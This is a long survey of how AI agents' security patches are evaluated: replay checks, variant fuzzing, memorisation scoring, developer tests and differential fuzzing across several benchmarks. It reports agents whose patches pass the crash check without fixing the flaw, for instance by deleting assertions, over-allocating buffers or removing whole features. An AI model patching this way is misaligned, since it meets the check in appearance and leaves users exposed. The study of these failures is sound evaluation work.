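The study starts from *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark that uses only the replay check. A patch succeeds if the program compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the flaw on the original crash input. Lee, Zhang and colleagues inspected their own reference patches by hand, partly to weed out any that merely deleted the vulnerable code, but agents' patches get no such inspection. Their best agent succeeded on 34% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues gave a 300-task version to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol with a limit of $5 per task, and it succeeded on 97.3%.

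Better models must account for much of that rise, but Shen and colleagues investigated two other causes. One is memorisation. The flaws and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen the developer's patch in training. To look for this, they scored how closely each patch resembled the developer's:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × token match + 0.3 × token match weighted towards keywords + 0.2 × syntax match + 0.2 × data-flow match

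The token scores compare the changed lines, keep additions separate from deletions, and ignore comments and the wording of error messages. The other two scores compare the surrounding code. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75, a threshold they set using 100 hand-labelled patches. On another 100 patches, the threshold flagged none that the reviewers considered different from the developer's.

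| Model | Memorised, model alone | Memorised, model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

The agents' patches were more similar to the developer's than those from the model alone, which is surprising because the model alone was given the code that the developer had changed, while the agents had to find it. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent gathers more context, which helps the model reproduce the old fix. But agents can also compile and test their work, so their patches are probably correct more often, and two correct fixes for a missing bounds check can look almost the same. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, and Shen and colleagues don't claim to know what was in the training data. Flaws fixed after a model's training ended would be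 a better test of whether it is reproducing old fixes.

The other cause is that agents tend to patch the place where the program crashed. Codex changed a function on the *crash stack*, the stack trace in the crash report, in 81% of its patches. In 92 of the tasks the developer's fix was outside the crash stack, but in 64% of these Codex still changed a function on it and passed the replay check.

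### Tasks that an old patch does not fit

Shen and colleagues designed the new benchmark to make both shortcuts less useful. They took flaws from ARVO, the dataset behind AutoPatchBench, and built each task as follows:

1. They kept a flaw only if the functions involved in the developer's fix were not on the crash stack. They also compared the functions on the crash stack, *F*c, with those on the call stack when the program first reached the fixed code, *F*p. The overlap |*F*p ∩ *F*c| / |*F*p ∪ *F*c| could be at most one half.
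2. They reversed the developer's fix to get a change that brings the flaw back, and searched the project's history for the newest version where that change still worked.
3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, swapping operands or moving a condition into a new function. The old patch then no longer fits.
4. They made a reference patch by hand, removing any unrelated changes from the developer's fix. If the fix missed the cause, they discarded the flaw.
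5. They kept the task only if a fuzzer worked with its harness and the project had usable unit tests.

In the file-loading program from the AutoPatchBench example, a fix in `read_header` and a crash in `parse` share three of five functions, an overlap of 0.6, so step 1 would exclude that flaw.

Step 4 removed fixes such as one that ARVO records for the graphics library Skia. It changed the width of a data type, so the harness interpreted its input differently. The original input no longer triggered a crash, but the overflow was still there.

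On the finished tasks, the share of patches that looked memorised fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the same three agents. The drop doesn't show how much of the 97.3% came from memory, because the tasks changed in other ways too. About 40% of the patches scored zero, meaning the agent edited entirely different code from the reference patch. Step 1 makes that more likely even for an agent that has memorised nothing.

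Step 1 also affects how far the results apply elsewhere, because it selects flaws for which a check at the crash site is likely to be wrong. The replay check therefore probably gives misleading results more often here than it would on a random sample of flaws.

### Following the crash path and then leaving it

Shen and colleagues fuzzed the *vulnerable* version of each program in two stages of ten minutes. The first stage uses ConcFuzz, a *directed* fuzzer, which means that it concentrates on a chosen part of the program. Shen, Kolluri and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Vulnerabilities Statistically From One Exploit*, built it to find where a flaw should be fixed, and tested it on the 43 flaws that FuzzRepair's developers later used. ConcFuzz explores the neighbourhood of the path that the crash input takes:

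1. It runs the crash input and records every branch on the way to the crash.
2. It changes bytes of the input and notes which branches each byte affects.
3. It picks a branch on the path and leaves alone the bytes that affect earlier branches. Changes to the other bytes produce inputs that usually follow the old path up to that branch. Some then continue along it, and others turn off.
4. If an input crashes the program by a new path, ConcFuzz also uses it as a starting point. After trying single bytes, it tries pairs.

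In the record parser example, the crash input is a type 1 record with length 40 and forty letters. No branch before the crash depends on the type byte, so ConcFuzz can change it freely and every result is a variant. One variant is enough to expose the narrow patch, which checks only type 1.

When ConcFuzz changes the length byte, the program rejects values above 40 because part of the name is missing. Values from 17 to 40 overflow the array, and those from 0 to 16 are harmless. ConcFuzz therefore produces both variants and harmless inputs close to the flaw. In the 2021 experiments it changed each byte 200 times, and that many changes would more likely than not include a length of exactly 16. That harmless input exposes the fault in the terminator patch, which variant replay misses.

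The second stage runs whichever ordinary fuzzer OSS-Fuzz uses with the harness. A single crash input is a poor seed because some fuzzers stop on it immediately. Shen and colleagues therefore first mutated it into up to ten inputs. They also set the fuzzer to continue after a crash.

#### Why the aim matters more than the time

In ten minutes, the directed stage found a median of 33 new variants per flaw, compared with four from the ordinary stage in the same time. At that rate, the ordinary stage would need more than 80 minutes to find 33.

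The ordinary fuzzer would probably need longer, because coverage-guided fuzzers discard most variants. Jiang, Gan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evocatio* that such a fuzzer keeps the first input that triggers a bug by a given path and treats later inputs that do the same as duplicates. It then moves on to unexplored code, so it tends to get further from the flaw as it runs. Shen and colleagues did not test longer campaigns, so nobody has measured how long the ordinary fuzzer would take to catch up.

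Targeted variants of a crash input can also defeat patches for publicly catalogued flaws. Evocatio, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, tries all 256 values of each byte in the crash input to find which bytes keep the program on the path to the bug and which change the bug's effect, such as the number of bytes overwritten. It then keeps the first set fixed and varies the second. The new crash inputs got past the patches for 7 of the 16 flaws tested, and one still worked on the latest version of the software.

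A large number of variants doesn't necessarily test a patch thoroughly, though. Four inputs that reach the flaw by other routes may reveal more than thirty-three that closely resemble the crash input. ConcFuzz never changes the length of the input directly, and by default it changes at most two bytes at a time. In the 2021 experiments it usually produced hundreds or thousands of distinct paths, but it produced only two in four hours on a flaw in the image-tracing program Potrace. Shen and colleagues don't report how many patches failed on the variants from each stage, which would show whether the ten-minute ordinary stage helped expose faulty patches.

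Collecting variants in advance saves a lot of fuzzing when many agents try to patch the same flaws. Running two ten-minute stages for each of the 213 flaws takes 71 hours. Fuzzing the patched code for ten minutes, with one patch per agent for each flaw, would take about 390 hours.

#### Sorting the inputs

Shen and colleagues ran every input on both the vulnerable program and the program with the reference patch. An input is a variant if it triggers the reported crash in the vulnerable program but doesn't crash the program with the reference patch. An input is harmless if neither program produces a sanitizer report. They left out all other inputs, so an old bug that crashes both programs cannot make a correct patch fail.

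A patch fails *security validation* if any variant causes a sanitizer report. The patched program may reject the variant or process it safely. In the record parser, a patch could pass by either rejecting a forty-letter name or shortening it to sixteen letters, regardless of which the reference patch does.

### What must stay the same on harmless inputs

The requirements for harmless inputs are stricter, because there the reference patch defines the right result. *Semantic validation*, as Shen and colleagues call it, has three parts:

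| Check | Requirement | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer reports | none on any harmless input | 95.7% |
| Output comparison | same results as with the reference patch | 75.5% |
| Unit tests | pass every test that the reference patch passes | 79.9% |
| All three | | 63.4% |

About one patch in 23 caused a new sanitizer report, so mistakes like the one in the terminator patch seem to be much less common than changes in behaviour. The true share may be higher, because the inputs came from fuzzing only the old program.

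For the output comparison, Shen and colleagues modified each harness to record the results after the program processed the input. Depending on the program, these might be decoded values, parsed objects or file contents. They built and ran the reference version three times and dropped inputs whose results varied.

Random inputs are often too malformed to give a useful result. One harness for the chemistry library RDKit expects a file describing a molecule, and it returned the same failure value for all raw fuzzer output. Shen and colleagues therefore wrapped each input in the smallest file that the parser would accept. They required at least one comparable input per task, which is a low minimum if the patch changes a rarely used case.

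Without the output comparison, the share of tasks that agents solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. The difference ranged from 4.7 points for the weakest agent to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. Far more patches failed the comparison, but most of them also failed another check. Shen and colleagues reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed *only* the output comparison, and every one was wrong. This is good evidence that the comparison rarely rejects correct patches, although it comes from one agent.

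### How the agents scored

Each agent received the code, the crash input, the sanitizer report, and commands to build the program and replay the input, but could not search the web. The AIxCC systems are Atlantis from Team Atlanta, Buttercup from Trail of Bits and RoboDuck from Theori, all running current models. OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with different models.

| Agent | Stops the original crash input | Stops all variants | Solved (also passes the harmless-input checks) |
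|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches passed the replay check but only 45.3% passed every check, so using replay alone inflated the pass rate by a factor of 1.83.

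Converting the percentages into numbers of patches shows how much of the difference came from variants:

| Agent | Passed replay | Failed on a variant | Failed only on harmless inputs or unit tests | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 33 | 48 | 126 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 | 47 | 40 | 121 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 166 | 36 | 36 | 94 |

Variant replay thus caught 41% to 54% of the patches that passed the replay check but failed later. Meta's ten minutes of post-patch fuzzing caught a similar share, 43%, though the models and flaws differed. In both studies, roughly half of the wrong patches triggered no crash that the fuzzers could find.

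The extra checks also changed the ranking. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth on the replay check but eighth on tasks solved, behind OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had stopped far fewer of the original crashes. GPT-5 still led Gemini by nine points after the variant check, but fell behind once the patches were tested on harmless inputs and unit tests.

The AIxCC systems did worse than general-purpose agents, even with the same model. Buttercup and RoboDuck both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of their failures came from the software around the model. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup failed to find the relevant code and produced no patch. RoboDuck could end a run when a patch didn't apply or when the model wasn't confident enough to continue. Atlantis could spend up to $20 per task instead of $5. But some of its agents follow fixed procedures designed for older models, and one can change only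 one function per patch.

Raising the spending limit helped the best agents only a little. With a limit of $25, Codex's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5%, and it had stopped improving by $15. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents. The agents could replay only the original crash input while they worked, so once a patch passed, they had no test result to suggest that anything was still wrong.

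### A compiler error in mruby

Shen and colleagues use a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, to explain why they built the new checks. A patch for this flaw, which comes from SEC-bench, can stop the crash but leave most of the problem in place.

mruby first compiles a Ruby program into simple instructions, and a part called the virtual machine then runs them. The two have to agree on how to pass arguments to a function. Up to 14 arguments go into separate slots. If there are 15 or more, the compiler packs them into an array and puts the array in one slot.

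The report by Wong (2022), in *Out-of-bounds Read in mrb_get_args*, contains a crash input of a single line. Written more readably, with `s` as a string, it amounts to this:

```ruby
s[0,0,0,0,0, 0,0,0,0,0, 0,0,0, **{}] = 0
```

The line assigns a value to part of a string, with far too many indices. The brackets contain thirteen zeros followed by an empty set of keyword arguments. The assigned value also counts as an argument, making 15 in total, so the compiler should pack them. But its check for this kind of assignment used 14 instead of 13, so it put the arguments in separate slots.

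The virtual machine then reads a count of 15 and treats the first slot as a pointer to an array. But the slot contains 0, so the program crashes when the function `mrb_get_args` tries to read the array.

The crash stack in Wong's report lists `mrb_get_args`, the string function that called it and several functions of the virtual machine. It doesn't include `gen_assignment`, the compiler function with the mistake, because that function had finished before the crash. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022) also names `mrb_get_args` in its title, but the fix it lists changes `gen_assignment`. In GitHub's *codegen.c* commit, the developers write that the compiler must also pack the arguments when there are thirteen, because two more are coming.

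The agent patched the virtual machine to check whether the first slot contains an array before reading it as one. The original line no longer crashes, so the patch passes the replay check, but three problems remain.

The compiler still produces the wrong instructions for every assignment of this form, because the agent changed only how one piece of code handles those instructions.

Other code that reads arguments has no such check. Shen and colleagues found that a similar assignment to part of an array instead of a string still makes the program read out of bounds. Variant replay would reject the patch if the collection contained that case. But a fuzzer has to turn the string in Wong's line into an array and keep the line valid Ruby to produce that case, which is unlikely when it changes one or two bytes at a time.

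The string case can also go wrong without crashing. Suppose the first of the thirteen values is an array, such as `[0, 2, "x"]`. The agent's check passes because the value is an array, and the virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the complete list of arguments. The program would behave as though the line were `s[0, 2] = "x"` and ignore everything else. All the memory accesses are valid, so the sanitizer reports nothing. Only a comparison of results can reveal the error, and only if one of the harmless inputs has an array in that position.

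### Four ways to pass replay and fail later

Shen and colleagues looked at patches that had passed the replay check but failed a later one, and found four recurring patterns.

The most common mistake was an incomplete check near the crash, as in mruby. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures of this kind, 47 of Claude Code's 87, and 39 of 72 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one RDKit task, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it. This stopped that overflow, but the same bad values could still reach other arrays later in the program.

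Only 33 of Codex's patches failed on a variant, so at least eight of these 41 incomplete checks must have stopped every variant in the collection. Shen and colleagues caught those patches only because the patches also changed the program's behaviour on harmless inputs or broke a unit test.

In the second pattern, the agent also changes the wrong code, but the change does stop the crash. The patched program then gives wrong results. For example, a loop in assimp, a library for 3D models, skipped some faces of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. Fifteen of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison fit this pattern.

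Other patches delete the code that crashes. This can be correct, for example when a program frees the same memory twice and the patch removes one of the calls. But to fix an overflow in nDPI, the network-traffic library, Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections. This stopped the overflow, but the program no longer extracted that information.

The remaining pattern is a check that is too broad and rejects valid input, like `len >= 16` in the record parser. Agents made this mistake less often than they made checks too narrow, and it accounts for the other three of the 18 Codex patches. Shen and colleagues give no overall counts for the last three patterns, and some patches fit more than one.

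### What the checks still miss

Shen and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the bug's cause unfixed. If they reviewed all 126 of Codex's accepted patches, nine were wrong and Codex's true score was about 55%.

These patches made large changes to the surrounding code, and none of the stored inputs exercised the parts that mattered. Briefly fuzzing each patch that passes the stored inputs would be a natural addition, because fuzzing can explore code that the patch added. Shen and colleagues instead suggest using program analysis to determine which inputs reach both the agent's changes and the developer's.

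Flaws that cause a crash only some of the time also need repeated runs, as in the AIxCC final. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an evaluation that runs each crash input ten times. If a surviving flaw causes a crash in one run out of five, ten runs will miss it 11% of the time.

The most serious practical limit is the need for a reference patch. *DeepDiff* (2026) points out that nobody has one when repairing a real flaw. Without it, a tester has to compare crash reports to tell variants from unrelated crashes.

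The output comparison is affected more. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program's output with the vulnerable program's, as FuzzRepair did, and accept the same weakness. In the mruby case, this comparison could pass the agent's faulty patch and reject the developers' fix. When the first value is an array, the vulnerable program and the program with the agent's patch both silently use the wrong arguments, so their results match. The developers' fix makes the program use the right arguments, so its result differs.

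## PVBench and SlicePatch: wrong behaviour that causes no crash

In PatchBench, a patched program may do anything with an old crash input as long as the sanitizer reports nothing. Developers usually intend something more specific, and when they fix a flaw, they often add a test containing the result the fixed program should give. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used such tests to check patches written by language models.

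Yu and colleagues' benchmark, PVBench, has 209 flaws from 20 C and C++ projects, including the PHP and Python interpreters, LLVM and Google's JavaScript engine V8. Each flaw comes with a crash input, the project's existing tests and the developer's new test. They left out fixes that also changed the program's features, since a repair system cannot predict a feature that doesn't exist yet.

### An error message instead of ten numbers

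PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two limits. `range('a', 'e')` gives five letters and `range(1, 3)` gives three numbers, but `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the interpreter.

To choose between letters and numbers, the function gives each limit a type code: 4 for an integer, 5 for a decimal number and 6 for a string. A one-digit string such as `'0'` gets 7, because it could be a number or a character. Slightly simplified, the code then does this:

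```c
if (start_type >= 6 || end_type >= 6) {    /* is either one a string? */
    if (start_type + end_type < 12)        /* is the other a number? */
        goto handle_numeric_inputs;
    /* read the first character of both strings */
}
```

The type codes of two strings always add up to at least 12, so a smaller sum means that at least one limit is a number. But a sum of 12 or more doesn't mean that both limits are strings. The codes for 9 and `'0'` add up to 11, which works, but the codes for 9.9 and `'0'` add up to 12, so the interpreter treats 9.9 as a string and reads from a meaningless address.

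The developer replaced the sum with a separate check of each type, so the call now goes to the numeric code and returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The generated patch keeps the sum and, just before the read, throws an error if either limit is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests.

The error is still wrong. Banyard (2023), in *Define proper semantics for range() function*, a design document for PHP, explains that if either limit is a decimal number, the function converts both and returns decimal numbers. Under the same design, `range()` throws an error when a limit is an array, so only the language's definition determines which arguments should cause an error.

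Fuzzing the patched interpreter would never expose the mistake, because throwing an error does not cause a crash. PatchBench's output comparison would not include this call, since it compares results only on inputs that were harmless before the patch. The developer's test does expose the mistake, because it runs the old crash input and requires the ten numbers.

### What the developers' tests check

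Yu and colleagues found three kinds of test:

- *Output checking* compares the program's output on the crash input with a stored copy. Eleven projects do this, including PHP. One test for libxml2 stores the exact error message for an XML element that refers to itself.
- *Intermediate checking* suits libraries. The test calls the library's functions in the order that caused the crash and checks the result of each call. In a test for the data-storage library HDF5, the call that used to crash must return an error code.
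- *Self checking* suits interpreters, where the crash input is itself a program and the developer can add checks to it. One Python test requires `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` to raise a type error. It also tries a second invalid value that the crash input did not contain.

Developers typically get the expected result by running the fixed program on the crash input and recording what it does. Several projects have scripts for this.

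### 1,250 accepted patches that failed

Yu and colleagues tested three repair systems based on language models: PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent. Each ran with two models from 2025 and had five attempts per flaw.

| System | Model | Passed replay and existing tests | Also passed the new test | Share of accepted patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 523 | 40% |
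| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 465 | 42% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 217 | 50% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 205 | 48% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 205 | 32% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 87 | 42% |
| All | | 2,952 | 1,702 | 42% |

More attempts would not always have helped. For 59 of the 209 flaws, the usual tests accepted at least one patch, but every accepted patch failed the new test. Choosing the most common of several patches would also have failed for these flaws.

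In 54% of the failures, the system changed the right function but broke a rule of the program, as in the `range()` example. In another 41%, it changed a different function from the one the developer changed, usually one closer to the crash. In one Python flaw, a script deletes a required attribute of a class and then creates an object from it. The developer's patch makes creating the object fail with a proper error. The generated patch lets Python start creating the object and checks for a missing value much later, in a general-purpose function.

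Yu and colleagues attribute the remaining 4% to poor coding. One LLVM patch adds two signed numbers and then checks for overflow by testing whether the result is too small. Signed overflow is undefined in C++, so the compiler may delete the check, but UBSan would report the overflow. Yu and colleagues did not fuzz the 1,250 patches, so the 42% also includes an unknown number that fuzzing would have rejected.

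*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) seems to find the opposite problem, largely because it examined a different selection of patches. Its patches scored an average of 0.83 out of 1 for preserving the program's functions but only 0.25 for security. It scored every patch the models wrote, including those that did not stop the exploit, while Yu and colleagues looked for further mistakes only in patches that had already passed the replay check.

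### Do the tests reject safe alternatives?

A test recorded from one fix may reject an equally good one. For example, a libxml2 patch that detects the self-reference but words the error message differently fails the comparison with the stored output.

To defend the tests, Yu and colleagues compared all 1,702 passing patches with the developers' fixes. They judged 74% equivalent. Another 16% worked but were slower or harder to understand, and 10% bypassed a check and were wrong. This shows how often the tests accept a wrong patch, but not how often they reject a correct one. They also examined the 1,250 rejected patches, but sorted each into one of the three kinds of mistake above, with no category for a safe alternative. Changing a different function isn't necessarily a mistake, so the 41% in particular may include some correct patches.

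The main result does not depend much on this. Counting both the 1,250 failures and the 172 patches that avoided a check, 48% of the accepted patches are wrong. If one in five rejections were unfair, the share would still be about 40%.

The 172 patches also include ways of stopping a crash without repairing the flaw. Some allocate far more memory than the program needs, so that a bad index still lands inside the buffer. Others delete a failing assertion, or change a variable just before it so that the condition holds. In 40 of the 209 flaws, the crash comes from an assertion, which is the program's own safety check. Once that check is removed, a fuzzer finds nothing unless the bad value causes another error later.

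The new test, like a reference patch, exists only after the developer has fixed the flaw. Yu and colleagues leave writing such tests without a fix to future work.

### SlicePatch: attacks that use only valid memory

Web applications often lack even ordinary tests. Wang and Meng studied 12 PHP applications in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing* (2026), and seven had no test suite. Their repair system, SlicePatch, therefore runs the application before and after the patch and compares the two runs.

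The flaws are also of a kind that memory sanitizers cannot report. In *SQL injection*, an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Suppose a hospital's website searches for a patient like this:

```php
$sql = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '" . $_GET['name'] . "'";
```

If the visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the condition is true for every patient and the database returns all the records. The interpreter and the database both work as designed, and every memory access is valid.

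Suppose a model's patch rejects any name that contains `OR`. It blocks this exploit, but SQL keywords work in upper or lower case, so the same attack with `or` still works. The patch also rejects a search for ORLANDO, which used to succeed. A correct patch sends the name to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats it as code.

#### How the comparison works

Wang and Meng call their method *directed differential fuzzing*:

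1. SlicePatch confirms that the exploit works on the original application, then replays it on the patched one. If the attack still succeeds, it rejects the patch.
2. It starts two copies of the application, one with the original code and one with the patch.
3. It takes the web address and parameters from the exploit, and collects further values from the code that the patch changed, such as constants in comparisons. The fuzzer combines and mutates these.
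4. It sends every request to both copies. No attack may succeed on the patched copy, and PHP must not report a syntax error or a fatal error there. For harmless requests, both copies must return the same status code and the same page, apart from details such as timestamps and random tokens.
5. If the responses differ, it sends the request again and counts the difference only if it persists.
6. If the patch fails, it tells the model which condition the patch broke and asks for a new version.

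In the experiments, 24 fuzzers ran for an hour on each candidate. The hospital patch would fail as incomplete on the lower-case attack, and it would also fail on the search for ORLANDO because it changes the response to a harmless request.

#### When a difference is intended

SlicePatch treats any lasting difference on a harmless request after the patch as damage, whereas attacks are expected to have a different result. It has no separate step for deciding whether a change was intended.

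This rule can reject a correct patch. In the original program, a search for O'Brien causes an error because the apostrophe ends the name too early and breaks the database command. With the correct patch, the search finds the patient. If the fuzzer counts this search as a harmless request, the rule flags the corrected result as a regression.

FuzzRepair's comparison with the unpatched program has the same weakness. In *DeepDiff*, a similar comparison for C and C++ programs found 64% of the patches that had changed behaviour, while the usual checks found 6%. But it also flagged some of the developers' own fixes. For example, the smart-card library OpenSC freed a file record when a result code was 0 and then used it again. The developer changed the condition so that the program frees the record and stops when the code is negative. This repairs the flaw but also changes what happens with negative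 codes, which had never caused a crash. *DeepDiff* therefore treats a difference as a reason for a person to review the patch. SlicePatch sends the difference straight back to the model, which may then undo a good change.

#### Results on 96 flaws

The 96 flaws were 67 SQL injections, 22 cases of *cross-site scripting* (where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser) and seven *command injections* (where the attacker's text runs as a command on the server). With GPT-5, SlicePatch repaired 91 of them, and people reviewed every successful patch. Without the fuzzing step, it repaired 80. The extra 11 came from rejecting bad patches and from the feedback the model received, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

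SlicePatch rejected about 7,000 patches from seven models:

| Reason for rejection | GPT-5 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|
| The original exploit still worked | 204 | 4,502 |
| A variant of the exploit worked | 25 | 592 |
| PHP reported an error | 26 | 862 |
| The response to a harmless request changed | 1 | 1,046 |

Wang and Meng report that 35.7% of all rejected patches failed after replay. They conclude that over a third of seemingly correct patches would have been wrongly accepted without fuzzing, but most rejected patches never seemed correct. A better estimate divides the number of patches that fuzzing rejected by the number that passed replay, including the successful ones. For GPT-5, fuzzing rejected 52 of the roughly 143 patches that passed replay, or 36%. For all seven models together, the share was about 82%.

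Half of GPT-5's 52 failures were PHP errors. A page that no longer loads cannot be attacked, so such a patch passes the replay check, but any test that opens the page would catch the error. Only one of GPT-5's failures was due to a changed response, and nearly all of the changed responses came from two older models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. GPT-5's patches may have done little damage of this kind, or the requests used in the comparison may have been too similar to the exploit to reveal it.

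Wang and Meng also report that the fuzzing step rejected correct patches for two flaws, in the medical-records system OpenEMR and the database tool phpMyAdmin. The pages involved can change permissions or database settings, so a request could alter one copy and not the other. Later patches then failed because the databases no longer matched. Restoring both databases between tests would solve this, but Wang and Meng decided it would take too long.

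The step also accepted a broken patch for the photo gallery Piwigo. A syntax error had disabled the login page, and the fuzzer tried to log in for the whole hour. It found no successful attack and no error, so the patch passed. Wang and Meng have since changed the fuzzer to treat repeated login failures as a failed test.

### Flaws with no general alarm

To find injection flaws, testers need a detector for successful attacks in place of a sanitizer. Such detectors exist because injection leaves recognisable signs, such as a database command whose structure the visitor has changed. With one, testers can still use variant replay and post-patch fuzzing. Wang and Meng believe their method could handle any flaw with a repeatable exploit, but the fuzzer they use detects only these three types.

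Access-control flaws are harder to test because a successful attack can look exactly like normal use. Suppose a logged-in patient can open somebody else's medical record by changing a number in the web address. The page loads correctly and contains a genuine record. Comparing the patched site's responses with the original's would favour a patch that does nothing, because a correct patch refuses a request that the original answered. The tester needs a rule about who may see which record, and a test that logs in as two different patients and tries to break that rule.

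Detecting logic errors also requires a rule specific to the application. If an online shop accepts an order for −1 items and pays the customer, the program has done its arithmetic correctly. Somebody has to specify that quantities must be positive before a fuzzer can search for orders that break that rule.

People can write such tests for individual flaws. PatchEval, a benchmark of 230 flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go, tests patches with an exploit and the project's unit tests, but only 176 of the flaws have both, according to *ExploreRepair* (2026). An exploit test also only replays a known attack, and a fuzzer cannot extend it to other attacks without a rule for recognising them.

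## OSS-Fuzz and CodeMender: fuzzing that continues after a fix is merged

When a sanitizer can detect a flaw, testing can continue after the developers accept a patch. Google's OSS-Fuzz rebuilds more than 1,000 open-source projects as their developers change them and keeps fuzzing the newest version of each. A patched program therefore gets months of further fuzzing, free for its developers.

### When OSS-Fuzz counts a bug as fixed

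OSS-Fuzz marks a bug as fixed without waiting for those months to pass. ClusterFuzz, the system that runs its fuzzers, stores the crash input for each bug and, according to Google's *Fixing a bug*, replays it daily on the latest build. Once the input no longer causes a crash, ClusterFuzz marks the bug as fixed, lists the range of code changes that contains the fix, and comments on the report that it has verified the fix.

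This check replays one input. If a developer merges the narrow patch for the record parser, the type 1 record stops crashing and ClusterFuzz closes the report. The fuzzers then keep running on the patched parser. If one of them produces a type 2 record, the overflow can appear again in a new report.

Continuous fuzzing does not specifically target the patch, so it may take a long time to find a crash that the patch failed to fix. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, analysed 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports and found that the bugs had a median lifespan of 324 days, although developers dealt with them a median of two days after detection. The fuzzers may not have searched for a bug throughout its lifespan, because the bug may be older than the harness that reaches it.

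If ClusterFuzz cannot reliably reproduce a crash that has a bug report, it closes the report after two weeks of fuzzing without the crash. Google advises developers to merge a speculative fix for such crashes and wait. This rule is closer to post-patch fuzzing than the rule for reliably reproducible crashes.

### The checks on CodeMender's patches

Since 29 July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has also proposed patches. When it finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it sends the crash details and the relevant code to CodeMender, Google DeepMind's repair agent, and attaches the resulting patch to the report. Enrolled projects receive these patches unless they opt out or restrict AI-written code.

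Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, give four checks:

- The patched program compiles cleanly.
- The crash no longer occurs.
- The functional tests show no regression.
- A Google engineer reviews the patch, as a temporary measure during the beta.

They do not mention fuzzing the patched program or replaying variants.

DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) lists fuzzing and differential testing among the tools that help the agent find the causes of flaws, but it doesn't present fuzzing as a required step. For checking a change, it describes a language model that compares the old and new code for regressions, another that judges whether a function still does the same job, and human review of every patch. By October 2025, CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects.

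Google also sells CodeMender separately. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a version that confirms a flaw by building and running an exploit, then tests its fix and leaves approval to the customer's developers. The description doesn't specify the tests. CodeMender may fuzz some of its patches, but none of the three accounts describes this as a requirement for submitting one.

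The engineer's review is therefore important. In the AIxCC follow-up study, experts rejected about four in ten patches that had passed the same three automatic checks. CodeMender's rejection rate may be much lower, since it is a different agent with extra checks, but Kilian and Ingram give no figure. If the review ends with the beta, the project's maintainers may be the first people to examine a patch.

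CodeMender can also make changes that depend less on finding every variant. In the image library libwebp, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. These checks apply to inputs nobody has thought of as well as to the known crash input. Popa and Flynn write that, with these annotations in place, attackers could not have exploited a libwebp overflow that they used against iPhones in 2023.

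### Human fixes that left the flaw in place

Fixes written by people go through the same daily replay, and some of the resulting records are wrong. *ARVO* rebuilt old versions of OSS-Fuzz projects and replayed the stored crash inputs. The original input still crashed the latest version for more than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed, about 3% of the records examined.

The original crash input still works in these cases, so they are not examples of narrow patches. *ARVO* does not explain how each bug came to count as fixed, but in one case OSS-Fuzz credited the repair of a heap overflow to a change that only edited a README file. The real fix, which corrected the size of a memory copy, came nearly two years later. Until then, attackers could find a working crash input for the unfixed flaw through the public record.

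A crash can also stop because somebody changed the harness or the compiler settings. *ARVO* can mistake such a change for a fix, because it searches for the earliest change after which the crash input no longer causes a crash. From a manual check of 300 cases, the researchers estimate that 89.4% of the fixes they located are correct. Most of the others suppressed the crash without repairing the flaw.

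#### Incomplete patches that agents found by accident

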